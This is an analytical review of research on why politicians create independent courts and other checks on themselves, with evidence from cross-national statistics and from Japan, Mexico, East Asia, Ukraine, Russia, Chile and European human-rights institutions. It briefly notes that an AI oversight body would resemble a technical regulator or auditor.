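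Most autocrats who lose power lose it to coups or uprisings, so electoral competition is a poor measure of how likely they are to keep it. Davis (2024), in *The "Case" for Independent Courts*, therefore built another measure of insecurity, using data on autocracies from 1960 to 2010. Davis first estimated how the risk of regime breakdown varied with the leader's age, civil unrest and economic crisis. Age and unrest raised the risk, while crisis had no statistically clear effect. Davis then used the estimated risk to predict how independent the courts were, controlling for national income, the age of the court, the type of regime and the leader's time in office.

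The outcome measure was latent judicial independence, a score from 0 to 1 that Drew Linzer and Jeffrey Staton calculated from eight existing measures. Regimes at greater risk had more independent courts, as the theory predicts. The association was statistically significant but looks small. Each unit of estimated risk was associated with an increase of 0.015 in the score, compared with 0.039 for single-party rule.

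It is doubtful that this measures demand for insurance, because a regime can break down without its leader being punished. An elderly dictator may die in office, for example, which is not a risk that judges can insure against. Coups are also a problem, because officers who have just seized power illegally may not let a court stop them from killing their predecessor. Epperly and Zeng exclude such removals from their own account, arguing that law gives little protection against people who act outside it.

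### The danger of losing office

The insurance theory assumes that independent courts protect leaders from punishment after they leave office. *The Provision of Insurance?* (Epperly 2013) was the first study to test this assumption, with data on what happened to leaders after they left office between 1960 and 2004. Leaders were significantly more likely to go unpunished if the courts were independent. The association held in new and old democracies and at different levels of economic development.

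This is encouraging for the theory but not conclusive. In countries where political rivals tolerate one another, governments may both spare their predecessors and leave judges alone, without one causing the other. Also, independent courts protect leaders only against prosecutions that lack a proper basis. A leader who has stolen public money might be safer with judges who take instructions from a friend.

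Epperly and Zeng combined the danger of losing office with the chance of losing it. For the chance, they used an index by the political scientist Witold Henisz, which rises as opposition parties hold more of the legislature and falls if those parties are fragmented. For the danger, they took the share of a country's leaders since the Second World War who had suffered prison, exile or death after leaving office. By 1970 this share was over 60% in Venezuela, 12.5% in Costa Rica and zero in India. They then calculated:

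**demand for insurance = competition × (1 + share of former leaders punished)**

If competition is 0.4, demand is 0.4 in a country that has punished no former leader and 0.8 in a country that has punished all of them. Adding 1 keeps demand above zero in the first country, where a leader might still fear being the first to go to prison. But it departs from the formula in the paper's own model, in which demand is zero when there is no danger. It also makes the measure depend heavily on competition. In the 57% of observations where the country had punished no former leader, demand equals the competition score.

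They studied 85 democracies from 1960 to 2006, again with latent judicial independence as the outcome. Higher demand was associated with more independent courts, even when they compared each country only with itself and accounted for its wealth and the age of its democracy.

A correlation between demand for insurance and judicial independence does not show that the demand caused the independence. Independent judges can keep elections fair, which would make independence correlate with competition even if politicians never thought about insurance. They can also prevent the punishment of former leaders, which lowers measured demand and would hide part of any real effect. These errors push in opposite directions, so the simple correlation could overstate or understate the effect of demand.

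To deal with this, Epperly and Zeng used instrumental variables. An instrument is something that changes the supposed cause but can affect the outcome in no other way. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. A government with oil income can spend money on voters without taxing them, so it is less likely to lose office. Oil production therefore stands in for the chance of losing.
2. Leaders notice what happens to their counterparts next door. The share of former leaders punished in neighbouring countries therefore stands in for the danger.
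3. Multiplying the two, again after adding 1 to the share punished, gives an instrument for demand. A second instrument uses foreign aid in place of oil.
4. The instruments predict each country's demand in each year, and only this predicted part of demand goes into the estimate of its effect on courts.

The effect was very large. Raising demand from 0.37 to 0.57, the range that covers the middle half of the observations, raised predicted independence by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread). Botswana's courts changed by about that much between the late 1970s and the mid-2000s. Raising demand from the lowest value in the data to the highest moved predicted independence from the level of the least independent courts in any democracy to that of the most independent.

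Such a large effect from one factor would be surprising. In the many alternative versions in Epperly and Zeng's appendix, the estimates that compare a country with itself lie between 0.01 and 0.04, while those that use instruments lie between about 0.4 and 0.8. Instruments can legitimately produce a larger figure if the original measure of demand was inaccurate. They can also produce one misleadingly if they affect courts through something other than demand, and all three ingredients might. Oil money can corrupt judges directly. Countries whose neighbours jail or kill former leaders may share a regional history of coups that weakened their own courts. Foreign donors sometimes pay for judicial reform.

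Epperly and Zeng used a Sargan test to check whether their two instruments give compatible estimates. The instruments passed narrowly at the usual threshold. The test is also less demanding than it sounds, because both instruments contain the same information about neighbouring countries and so could be wrong in the same way.

The appendix raises a further difficulty. Researchers who multiply two variables normally also include each one separately, to see whether the product adds anything. The table gives results for the same 1,804 observations, with standard errors (a measure of uncertainty) in brackets. As a rough guide, an estimate is significant if it is at least twice its standard error.

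| What the analysis includes | Demand | Competition | Past punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand only | 0.44 (0.17) | – | – |
| Demand and both components | −2.34 (1.85) | 8.31 (5.69) | 2.78 (1.98) |
| Both components, without demand | – | −0.56 (0.26) | −0.55 (0.14) |

The coefficient on demand is no longer significant, or even positive, once the components of demand are added to the model. Epperly and Zeng treat this as a reason to use demand alone, arguing that the theory concerns the product itself, so the components don't belong in the analysis. They have a point about the second row, because the three variables overlap so much that the method can barely separate their effects, which makes the standard errors large.

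In the third row, which is harder to dismiss, more competition and more past punishment each went with less independent courts, the opposite of what the theory predicts. This version failed the Sargan test, so its estimates may be unreliable too. But if the result depends this much on how the variables enter the analysis, it is weak evidence that leaders weigh danger and probability together as the model describes.

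Other checks gave the theory more support. The result held when Epperly and Zeng treated exile as less severe than prison and prison as less severe than death, although the new measures were so similar to the original that a different result was unlikely. When they counted only punishments from the past ten or twenty years, the estimate that used oil alone fell just short of significance, but the one that used both oil and aid remained significant.

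### Weak legislatures as a rival explanation

Competition might also make judges more independent without any politician intending it. Boston, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence*, argue that divided legislatures struggle to pass laws, so people who want change turn to the courts, and that the same divisions make it hard for legislators to retaliate against judges. In 2009, for example, Democrats had large majorities in Congress and opposed the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages. Yet a bill to repeal it died in a subcommittee. Campaigners went to court, and in 2013 the Supreme Court struck down parts of the act.

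Boston and colleagues tested this on 44 democracies that had lasted at least five years, again using latent judicial independence. They looked at three kinds of competition separately:

- **Fractionalisation** is the probability that two legislators picked at random belong to different parties.
- **Contestation** combines several indicators, and is higher where elections change who holds power more often and parties share power more.
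- **Volatility** is the extent to which an election changed the party make-up of the legislature.

Fractionalisation and contestation both predicted more independent courts. Volatility, the measure chosen to test the insurance theory, had an estimated effect close to zero.

The volatility result should count for little against the insurance theory. It rests on 55 observations from 14 European countries, and it measures how an election turned out, whereas the theory is about what the government expected beforehand. A government that loses in an unexpected landslide had no reason to insure itself, and the new government may have enough seats to attack the court. Boston and colleagues do not regard the result as evidence against the theory. Their contestation result fits the insurance theory about as well as it fits their own, since frequent turnover should make politicians want protection.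 That result is also less reliable than it looks, because they had to fill in over a third of the contestation scores with statistical estimates.

Their explanation is still a serious problem for the other studies. Epperly and Zeng measure the chance of losing office with the Henisz index, which is based on how much of the legislature the opposition controls. A strong opposition may well win the next election, but it can also block an attack on the courts now. A government facing one might leave judges alone because it lacks the votes to move against them.

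Boston and colleagues suggest a way to tell the two explanations apart. If politicians deliberately strengthen courts, they should do so by passing laws, and researchers could check whether they pass them when they expect to lose. If judges are merely taking advantage of a divided legislature, their actual independence could rise while the law stays the same. The difference matters for anyone hoping to use competition to build a lasting check, because judges who are free only because the legislature is divided could lose their freedom at the next landslide, just when the losing party needs them.

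### Measuring expectations, independence and cost

These studies infer what leaders believed about the next election from seat shares or past results, and the inference can be badly wrong. One of Epperly and Zeng's checks treats any score below the average for democracies on the Henisz index as no chance of losing. They mention that this includes the United States in much of the 1960s and around 1980, when its score was slightly below that average. Yet the presidency changed parties in 1961, 1969 and 1981.

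The measure of independence also has problems. Epperly and Zeng, Davis, and Boston and colleagues all use the Linzer and Staton score, so any fault in it affects all three studies. The score combines eight measures, which reduces their random errors but not any error they share. For instance, if observers tend to assume that a country with competitive elections also has independent judges, the score will make competition look more important than it is. A newer version adds two ratings from the Varieties of Democracy project, a large survey of experts. Epperly and Zeng used the older version because Epperly has serious doubts about whether those ratings are valid.

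Independence also tends to change slowly, and Boston and colleagues found that it varied more between countries than within them. Comparing a country with itself over time is the most trustworthy method, but it leaves relatively little change to explain. There is much more variation between countries, but they also differ in many other ways that could account for the results.

No study has measured the premium, which Epperly and Zeng also treat as constant. Counting rulings against the government would not measure it reliably, since governments sometimes welcome a defeat that shifts the blame. The premium can also differ between parties in the same country. Many American Democrats think the present Supreme Court obstructs their policies and, through its rulings on campaign finance and voting, hurts their chances of winning elections. The Court's independence is therefore a greater burden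 to them than to Republicans. Epperly and Zeng suggest that where each side sees the other as an existential threat, the theory's prediction could reverse, because a court that has taken a side becomes part of the threat.

A close race can therefore increase both the value of insurance to leaders and the sacrifice they must make to get it. A statistical estimate of the effect of competition measures only the net effect, which might be positive in an established democracy and negative in a new one. Aydın's opposite results could then arise even if leaders in both made exactly the calculation the theory describes. But as long as nobody can measure the sacrifice, a defender of the theory can explain away almost any unfavourable result by saying that the sacrifice must have been large.

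## Country histories of courts under dominant and competing parties

A single country's history can provide details missing from the statistics, including what a governing party gave up and whether the court still protected the party years later. Japan is a useful first case because one party governed it for almost forty years with little reason to fear defeat.

### Japan: a party that expected to win

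The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) held power in Japan from 1955 to 1993. The constitution guarantees judges' independence, but ordinary judges have careers much like those of civil servants. They join the courts in their late twenties and change posts about every three years. A personnel office called the Secretariat, staffed by judges, decides who works in Tokyo, who goes to a small branch office, and how quickly each judge's pay rises. The Secretariat answers to the Supreme Court, and the cabinet appoints the Supreme Court's justices. The LDP generally chose people in their sixties, who had to retire at 70 and so had little time to change their views.

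Ramseyer and Rasmusen tested whether the party's preferences reached ordinary judges through this chain of appointments. They identified judges who had ruled on politically sensitive questions and measured how much of the next ten years each spent in prestigious posts or in branch offices. They controlled for seniority, education, productivity and the quality of the judge's earlier posts.

| Ruling against the LDP's position | Judges who heard such cases | Judges who ruled that way | Later careers |
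|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's armed forces or the US bases are unconstitutional | 47 | 5 | Fewer prestigious posts |
| Electoral districts that favour rural voters are invalid (before the mid-1980s) | 89 | 7 | More time in branch offices |
| The national government must halt a disputed action | 130 | 42 | Fewer prestigious posts |

The evidence on electoral districts is the most persuasive. The LDP long depended on rural districts, which had too many representatives for their shrinking populations. Its leaders later decided to seek city voters' support instead, and by the mid-1980s they wanted the districts redrawn. Judges who struck down the old districts had worse careers only if they did so before then. A Secretariat that simply disliked bold judges would have punished judges in both periods. Similarly, judges who issued orders against local governments, many of which the LDP no longer controlled,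 did not have worse careers.

In two of the three disputes, though, very few judges rebelled. Ramseyer and Rasmusen also used one-tailed tests, which detect an effect only in the predicted direction and are therefore easier to pass. On the more common two-tailed test, the penalty for striking down electoral districts would still be significant, but the penalties for ruling against the armed forces and for granting orders against the government would not.

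Ramseyer and Rasmusen also studied about 500 judges hired between 1959 and 1968, including 140 who had belonged to the Young Jurists League, a communist-leaning lawyers' group. On average, judges took about 22 years to reach their first post with administrative duties, which reportedly indicates a certain level of pay. League members took almost a year longer than their peers, but Ramseyer and Rasmusen warned that this result was not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis.

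Fukumoto and Masuyama (2015), in *Measuring Judicial Independence Reconsidered*, reanalysed a corrected version of the data and found that leftist judges were not promoted later than other judges. They objected to how Ramseyer and Rasmusen had handled judges who never reached the post, dropping 164 who left early and treating another 83 who left later as if they had been promoted on the day they left. Fukumoto and Masuyama instead used survival analysis, which can include judges who have not yet been promoted, and allowed for some judges never getting the post. They also used matching to compare each leftist judge with similar judges outside the group.

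This seriously weakens the claim that leftists had to wait longer, but the courts may still have discriminated against them. Ramseyer (2009), in *Predicting Court Outcomes Through Political Preferences*, describes an earlier version of the critics' paper as finding that leftists had more trouble getting onto the track to a prestigious post but advanced no more slowly once on it. The reanalysis also concerns group membership, so it does not overturn the findings about particular rulings.

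Scholars disagree about who controlled Japan's judges. John Haley, an American specialist in Japanese law, accepts that judges know a sensitive ruling can affect their careers, but he argues that senior judges supervise their colleagues strictly to keep politicians out. Ramseyer replies that discipline imposed to satisfy politicians is still political control. Either account could explain the same record of deference, and ordinary judges are not entirely free under either one.

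Japanese cabinets have sometimes overridden the legal profession on Supreme Court appointments. By custom, the Supreme Court, the bar federation and the prosecutors recommend candidates for most vacancies. Sato (2025), in *Cabinet rejection of Supreme Court candidates in Japan*, examined appointments from 1949 to 2024 and found 25 in which the cabinet rejected a recommended candidate or ignored a professional body's objection. Many were in the 1960s and 1970s. Some reflected quarrels between the recommending bodies, so they don't all show a party imposing its policies. But the count misses cases in which the professionals proposed only people they knew the cabinet would accept.

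Japan's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) unexpectedly lost power in 1993 after the party split. *The Case for Managed Judges* (Ramseyer and Rasmusen 2006) uses the change in government to test whether judges' careers changed under other leaders. In a later article, Ramseyer reports that they did not, and that judges from the Young Jurists League remained in less attractive posts. He also found that the Supreme Court justices appointed by the new prime ministers did not write noticeably different opinions from the justices the LDP had chosen.

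The LDP's behaviour up to 1993 fits the insurance theory, since the party was confident of winning and did little to free judges from its influence. The period after 1993 is harder to interpret. Under the theory, the LDP's fragile successors should have wanted more independent courts, but they had little time to create them. Their appointees became a majority on the Supreme Court only in September 1995, four months before the LDP regained the premiership. Several of their leaders had also come from the LDP, so they may have feared its return less.

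### Mexico: a party that saw defeat coming

Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had governed since 1929, but by 1994 it could no longer be sure of winning. Its official share of the presidential vote had fallen from 94% in 1976 to 49%. In December 1994 the new president, Ernesto Zedillo, proposed a much stronger Supreme Court that could strike down laws for the whole country. Previously, when the court found a law unconstitutional, its ruling protected only the person who had sued.

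Finkel's *Judicial Reform as Insurance Policy* argues that the PRI designed the court's new powers to protect itself where it was already losing. The court could settle disputes between levels of government, which would help the party challenge states and cities run by its opponents. A large enough minority of a legislature could also ask the court to review a new law that the legislature had passed, which would help the PRI wherever it ended up in opposition.

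The PRI also limited the power it gave the court. Eight of the eleven justices had to agree before the court could strike down a law. Legislators had only 30 days after a law's publication to challenge it, so they could not challenge laws the PRI had passed in earlier decades. The court also could not use this power to review electoral rules. Finkel takes this last exclusion as a sign that the PRI did not expect to control the new court.

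The reform also resulted from a bargain. Amending the constitution required two-thirds of both houses, and the PRI no longer had that many seats in the lower house. It needed the votes of the conservative National Action Party (PAN), which obtained several concessions. Zedillo had wanted to require 45% of a legislature's members to bring a challenge, and the PAN got this reduced to 33%, a share it already held in many northern states. It also got the post of attorney general and, by one account, at least four sympathetic justices.

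Finkel infers the PRI's motives mostly from its declining vote and the details of the reform, which is weaker evidence than a record of its leaders discussing defeat. *Judicial Reform in Mexico* (Inclán Oseguera 2009) attributes the reform instead to the government's need to look legitimate when competition was growing and the old court had a poor reputation. Both explanations predict a reform at about this time. The powers given to the court fit Finkel's explanation better, because a government mainly concerned with its image had no obvious need to match them so closely to its own losses. But Zedillo also replaced the entire Supreme Court, which would make sense if he wanted to show a break with the past.

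The timing fits a pattern that Finkel finds elsewhere in Latin America. A government risks little by announcing a judicial reform, but carrying it out creates judges who may rule against the government. A ruling party therefore has good reason to delay carrying out the reform until it expects to need the courts' protection. In *Judicial Reform in Argentina in the 1990s*, Finkel argues that governments become more likely to carry out such reforms as their chances of re-election fall.

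The court did constrain the PRI while the party still held the presidency. After a further reform in 1996 allowed the court to hear electoral cases, PRI legislators in the state of Quintana Roo passed a law guaranteeing a majority of seats to whichever party came first. They expected the PRI to come first with less than 40% of the vote. In 1998 all eleven justices struck the law down. Two years later the court ordered Zedillo to give Congress secret banking records that might show illegal financing of PRI campaigns, including his own. He complied, although by then the PRI had lost the presidential election and he was about to leave office.

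The PRI soon benefited from the court it had created as insurance. In 2001 the new president, Vicente Fox of the PAN, issued a decree letting private companies sell more of their surplus electricity to the state. Legislators from the PRI and the left-wing Party of the Democratic Revolution challenged the decree, one of Fox's main policies, and in 2002 the court struck it down with eight of eleven votes, the minimum required.

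Competition also helped the judges directly. Before 1994, justices often left the court for better political jobs, which gave them a reason to please the PRI. Finkel notes that once several parties could win, justices could not know which one would hand out future jobs, so favouring the government was less likely to help their careers. Japanese judges under the LDP, by contrast, knew which party would control their next promotion.

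### How Mexico's insurance lapsed

The court remained in place as the presidency passed to the PAN in 2000, back to the PRI in 2012, and to Andrés Manuel López Obrador and his new party, Morena, in 2018. The court struck down several of López Obrador's measures, including changes to the electoral authority in 2023. In June 2024 his chosen successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, won about 60% of the vote. Morena and its allies also won more than two-thirds of the lower house and came within a few seats of two-thirds of the Senate.

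That September, with the help of a few senators elected for other parties, they amended the constitution to replace all federal judges through popular elections in 2025 and 2027, and to cut the Supreme Court from eleven members to nine. Opponents asked the court to strike down parts of the amendment. Seven of the eleven justices were willing, but the PRI's 1994 rule required eight, so the overhaul of the court went ahead. Finkel had warned that the rule could damage respect for the court by leaving a law in force after seven justices had found it unconstitutional.

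About 13% of voters took part in Mexico's first judicial election, in June 2025. Three of the nine people they chose for the Supreme Court were sitting justices whom López Obrador had nominated. The new court took office that September.

The insurance therefore worked for about thirty years. It protected the PRI against the PAN, which had helped to write the rules and also expected to lose elections. It failed once a party that had played no part in the bargain grew strong enough to change the constitution almost alone. The main legal barrier to an amendment had been the two-thirds vote required in both houses, which for three decades no government could reach without votes from its main opponents. Zedillo's own reform had also removed every sitting justice, so opponents of the 2024 amendment could not say that Mexico had never replaced a whole Supreme Court at once.

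### Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia: how the drafters divided power

In 1994 the PRI was still by far the largest party in Mexico, and it could set the terms of the reform even though it needed the PAN's votes. Ginsburg's 2003 book on new democracies in Asia compares three countries where power was divided to different degrees when politicians designed or revised their constitutional courts.

| Country | Division of power at the time | What became of the court |
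|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Three political camps, each with a real chance at the presidency | Strong from early on |
| Mongolia | A dominant former communist party facing new opponents | Active at first, then weakened by conflict with parliament |
| Taiwan | One party in control of a gradual transition | Cautious, then stronger as competition grew |

In 1987, South Korea's government and its opponents negotiated a new constitution that created a constitutional court. When their parties agreed to it, none of the three leading candidates could have been confident of winning the presidential election that December. The winner got about 37% of the vote, and the two main opposition leaders got about 28% and 27%. The president, the legislature and the chief justice each choose three of the court's nine members, and citizens can bring cases to it directly. The court has since struck down many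 laws, and it removed two impeached presidents from office, in 2017 and 2025.

Mongolia's drafters gave citizens access to the constitutional court too, but they let parliament reject the court's initial decisions, and the full court then had to decide again. The former communists won more than nine-tenths of the seats in the 1992 election. The court later ruled that members of parliament could not also serve as ministers, and parliament eventually amended the constitution to allow it.

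In Taiwan, the Nationalist Party kept the existing court and controlled the pace of reform. The court became bolder as the party's dominance weakened. In 1990, the court ordered the retirement of legislators who had held their seats since elections in mainland China in the 1940s.

The original designs fit the insurance theory well, since the country where power was most evenly divided created the strongest court. The later histories fit it less well. Taiwan's court began with less protection than Mongolia's but arguably became more effective, which suggests that competition after a court's creation can matter as much as competition at the start. Three countries are also too few to rule out other causes, such as differences in wealth and legal training.

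Regular alternation in power does not guarantee a court's safety either. Taiwan's two main parties had alternated in the presidency since 2000. Yet in December 2024 the opposition parties, which controlled the legislature, passed a law requiring at least ten justices to hear a constitutional case. Only eight were in office, so the court could not decide such cases for most of the following year.

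### Ukraine and Russia: pressure from a threatened government

The political scientist Maria Popova argues that in new democracies, a government that might lose the next election usually finds it more attractive to use the courts to avoid defeat than to try to make defeat safer. She calls this the theory of strategic pressure in *Judges and Politicians*, a chapter of her 2012 book on Russia and Ukraine.

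Popova's *Political Competition and Judicial Independence in Democracies* describes politics in the late 1990s and early 2000s as becoming more competitive in Ukraine and less so in Russia. Ukrainian leaders had a realistic chance of losing office, so the insurance theory would predict judges to be more independent there.

She collected about 1,000 decisions by lower courts between 1998 and 2004. Some concerned whether candidates could stand for parliament, and others were defamation suits against the media. She compared how often people on the government's side won with how often everyone else did. Courts in both countries favoured candidates who supported the government, but the bias was larger in Ukraine.

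Her explanation has three parts:

- **Obedient judges are most useful when office is most at risk.** A court can keep a rival off the ballot, ban a rally, or convict the businessman who pays for the opposition's campaign. Such rulings do more damage in a new democracy, where a party may consist of little more than its leader and a single newspaper. An established party with thousands of members and donors could survive them.
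- **Weak governments can still afford to apply pressure.** Passing a law against the courts requires votes that a weak government may lack. Cutting a court's budget, withholding a judge's benefits or sending the tax police requires only control of the executive. Inexperienced or frightened journalists may fail to expose it.
- **More cases become political.** A secure government can ignore a business dispute or a quarrel over a town election. A threatened one may care about both, if the company funds its opponents or the town might encourage them. More judges then come under pressure, and each is afraid to resist alone.

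Lower pressure on courts in Russia did not mean that the opposition was safer. Popova points out that President Vladimir Putin's government did not need to fight the liberal parties case by case in court because it could change the law on registering parties, and that change effectively destroyed two of them before the 2007 election. Someone who studied only court decisions could therefore wrongly conclude that a government respected judges' independence when it just didn't need their help.

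Differences in legal protection could also explain the contrast. *Politicians' Capacity to Pressure the Courts*, a later chapter of Popova's book, acknowledges that Russian judges had stronger legal protection than Ukrainian ones, so a theory based on legal rules makes the same prediction as hers. Two countries are too few to separate the explanations statistically, so Popova turns to qualitative evidence. *The More Authoritarian, the More Judicial Independence?* (Wang 2020) draws on China and Russia to suggest another mechanism, in which some authoritarian governments want independent courts, but competition weakens their control over local officials, who can then interfere with judges more easily.

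Ukraine's highest court also behaved differently from the lower courts. It sided with the opposition in the 2004 presidential election dispute, despite considerable pressure. This fits a theory by Gretchen Helmke, a political scientist who found that supreme court justices in Argentina turned against governments that were about to fall because they feared punishment by the next one. Popova thinks lower-court judges have less reason to do this, because their rulings matter less to a future government and the current one can harm them immediately.

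### When threatened leaders protect judges

The earlier worked example of the insurance model can show how these motives compete. A leader with a 60% chance of losing office did better with independent courts, as long as the courts did not affect that chance. But if obedient judges could reduce it to less than about 50%, the leader would prefer obedient judges.

Greater danger can make independent courts more attractive to a leader than pressure on judges. If the risk of punishment after defeat were 90% rather than 50%, the leader would prefer obedient judges only if they reduced the chance of losing to below about 38%, because independent courts would now prevent more harm. This supports Epperly's view, from his work on non-democracies, that danger makes independent courts more attractive as insurance. But a leader who expects the next government to take over the courts would do better to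 control the judges now.

Mexico's leaders had less reason to expect this in 1994 than leaders in the countries Popova has in mind. The PRI had existed for decades and could expect to compete in future elections even if it lost the presidency. The party most likely to succeed it had just helped design the court. In many new democracies, parties disappear after one or two elections and politicians do not know whether the rules will last. Popova adds that leaders there may have other ways to protect themselves, such as collecting compromising material about their opponents.

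The cases also differ in whether those in power needed their opponents' consent. The PRI could not amend the constitution without the PAN, and no side in South Korea could easily impose a constitution on the others. In both countries the opposition had a reason to demand a court that the government could not control. By contrast, a Ukrainian official who wanted a particular ruling from a district judge didn't need anyone's vote. This complicates the evidence for the insurance theory, because part of what looks like a ruling party's foresight may be a concession its opponents demanded in return for cooperating.

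The two theories also concern different courts and different kinds of decisions. Insurance theorists mostly study constitutional courts, whose rulings will restrict future governments. Popova studies lower courts that decide who may run in the next election. A threatened government could sensibly strengthen the constitutional court while interfering with the lower courts. The PRI did something similar in 1994, when it accepted judicial review of most new laws but barred the court from reviewing electoral rules for another two years.

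## Tests on regulators, transparency laws and other institutions

An AI oversight body would probably resemble a technical regulator or an auditor more than a court. Its staff would test models and inspect records, often before any harm occurs. Researchers have also looked for the insurance motive in such institutions, though less often than in courts.

### Agencies built to outlast their creators

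In 1989 the American political scientist Terry Moe argued that a group in power expects its opponents to inherit the agencies it creates, so it constrains those agencies with detailed mandates, rigid procedures and limits on political supervision. These constraints make the agencies less effective, even for their creators. The group accepts this as insurance, because its opponents will find the agencies harder to redirect.

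Moe treated uncertainty about the next election as constant. In *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, de Figueiredo (2001) let it vary in two repeated games. In the first, one of two groups wins power by chance each period and can scrap its rival's programme or leave it alone. The groups tolerate each other's programmes most easily when they are equally likely to win, which agrees with Stephenson's model of courts.

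In the second game, a group taking power for the first time can also insulate its programme so that the rival can never remove it, but the programme then loses a fixed share of its value. The weaker group gains the most from this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a programme is worth 1 per period to its supporters when it runs alone and 0.6 when the rival's programme runs beside it. Suppose also that the rival scraps whatever it can and does not insulate its own programme, and that the future counts as much as the present.

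- A group that holds power a fifth of the time gets 0.2 per period on average without insulation. With insulation that cost nothing, it would get 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.68. It should therefore insulate even if this destroys up to 71% of the programme's value.
- A group that holds power half the time should accept a loss of up to 38%.
- A group that holds power four-fifths of the time should accept a loss of only 13%.

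So mutual tolerance depends on both sides having a fair chance of winning, while insulation appeals most to a group that is usually out of power but briefly holds it. Such a group seldom has the chance to put insulation in place.

The second game also assumes that insulation lasts. This is partly realistic in the United States, where repealing a law normally takes both houses of Congress and the president. But de Figueiredo accepts that in a parliamentary system, where a new majority can repeal the protection, groups can rely only on mutual tolerance.

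He illustrates the model with two examples from American history. When Congress created the Federal Radio Commission in 1927, the broadcasters who wanted regulation had almost no organised opponents and little reason to fear any later. Congress gave the commission wide discretion, limited mainly by a duty to serve the public interest. Tariffs, by contrast, tended to rise under Republicans and fall under Democrats. Republicans controlled both houses in 18 of the 30 congresses between 1871 and 1931, and Democrats in five. In 1934 the Democrats, for decades the weaker party, moved much of the power over tariffs to the president, who was likely to favour freer trade than Congress did.

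These cases were chosen to fit the model, so they don't test it. The tariff case is also hard to fit to the model, because the Democrats of 1934 had recently won a landslide and went on to control Congress for most of the next sixty years. It fits only if they judged their prospects by the previous sixty years rather than by their recent win.

American states provide a proper test because they adopted administrative procedure acts, general laws on how agencies must make rules and decisions, at different times. *The Political Economy of State-Level Administrative Procedure Acts* (de Figueiredo and Vanden Bergh, 2004) found that states were more likely to adopt one when Democrats held power but seemed likely to lose it. States were also more likely to adopt one when a large Democratic majority in the legislature faced a Republican governor, which suggests that legislators wanted to restrain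 someone already in office.

The insurance theory predicts the first result, but it predicts the same for Republicans. Perhaps procedures mainly slow down changes to existing programmes, and Democrats had more programmes to protect. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) object more broadly that this line of research concentrates on politicians and officials and ignores what interest groups ask for.

### A central bank created on the way out

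Chile's central bank is a clearer case of a government acting because it expected to leave office. General Augusto Pinochet's military government lost a plebiscite on his rule in October 1988. A year later, shortly before the election that would replace it, the government passed a law making the central bank autonomous. The law gave the five board members staggered ten-year terms, and the constitution already barred the bank from lending to the government. In a 1998 article, the political scientist Delia Boylan argued that the reform was a "preemptive strike" to stop elected governments from undoing the outgoing regime's economic policies.

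The timing supports her argument, since Pinochet had governed for about fifteen years without an autonomous central bank. But the regime had to compromise on the first board, which had two members close to the regime, two close to the opposition and a president acceptable to both. As in Mexico in 1994, opponents who would later govern helped shape the check on government. The bank has kept its autonomy under governments of the left and the right.

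Evidence from one country cannot establish how much insurance matters in general. Many governments made their central banks independent in the 1990s, including some in no obvious danger of losing office, and a wish to reassure investors could explain much of this trend. An independent central bank also helps the government that created it while that government is still in power, if the bank lowers inflation and the cost of borrowing.

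### Freedom-of-information laws

A freedom-of-information law lets citizens demand government documents, which makes corruption riskier for ministers. Even so, more than 80 countries had passed one by 2014. Berliner's *The political origins of transparency* (2014) explains this by the access to government files that politicians lose when they leave office. A party that expects defeat can use a transparency law to keep some of that access and to watch its successors.

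Berliner estimated how quickly countries adopted transparency laws and found that adoption was more likely where the opposition posed a credible challenge and where control of the executive had changed hands often in recent years. But political competition could lead to transparency in other ways. For instance, a party in a close race might promise openness to win votes, and countries with competitive politics tend to have more active journalists.

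Berliner and Aaron Erlich tried to separate these explanations in a 2015 study of Mexico's 31 states and its capital. They found that states with more political competition passed information laws sooner, even after accounting for corruption, civil society and which party governed. Because the states held elections at different times, the researchers could compare the date of each law with the dates of elections and inaugurations. They found the most support for the insurance explanation. Every state had a law by 2007, when a constitutional reform guaranteed the right to information nationwide, so competition affected when states passed laws more than whether they did.

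Courts in the same states did not follow this pattern. *Political Competition and Judicial Integrity* found that competition alone poorly predicted whether Mexican states adopted reforms to insulate their courts from politicians. Its explanation is that competition makes politicians less resistant to neutral judges but also gives them electoral reasons to respect citizens' rights, so independent courts are easiest to create where people need them least. Politicians may also give up more by creating independent courts than by passing information laws, because an information law can embarrass a government but a court can cancel its policies. If so, politicians who fear defeat may agree to disclosure well before they agree to courts that can overrule them.

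### Human-rights courts

States can also use a treaty to restrain their own future governments. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik examined the closest precedent, the European Convention on Human Rights, in a 2000 article. The European governments that negotiated the convention in 1949 and 1950 disagreed over whether an international court should have compulsory authority over them and whether individuals should be able to bring complaints against their own state.

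Moravcsik found that the main supporters of enforcement through a compulsory court were new or recently restored democracies, including France and Italy. Most of the oldest democracies opposed it, including Britain, the Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries, as did less democratic governments such as those of Greece and Turkey. On his account, leaders of the new democracies feared that fascists or communists might take power at home, and wanted an outside body that could make dictatorship harder to establish. Britain's leaders saw little such danger, so a court had mostly disadvantages for them.

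This is the insurance calculation at the level of states, and it explains the pattern better than the idea that strong democracies imposed their values on weaker ones. Governments' later actions fit this explanation less well. The final treaty made both the court's authority and individual complaints optional. Individual complaints became possible in 1955, after six countries had accepted them, including the established democracies of Belgium, Denmark and Sweden. Italy accepted them only in 1973 and France only in 1981. Supporting a check in negotiations is easier than submitting to it, much as Finkel found with judicial reforms in Latin America.

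This protection soon proved limited in Greece. Army officers seized power there in 1967, and Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against the new regime under the convention. In December 1969, facing findings of torture and likely expulsion, the regime withdrew from both the convention and the Council of Europe, the organisation behind it. The treaty created difficulties for the dictatorship abroad but did not remove it. Greece rejoined in 1974, after the regime had collapsed for other reasons.

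### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A government that wants a check to work after it has left office must also design the check so that the actor being overseen can't quietly control it. The best evidence on how to do this comes from a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had been required to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom they chose and paid. Auditors could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row and could lose their certification for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

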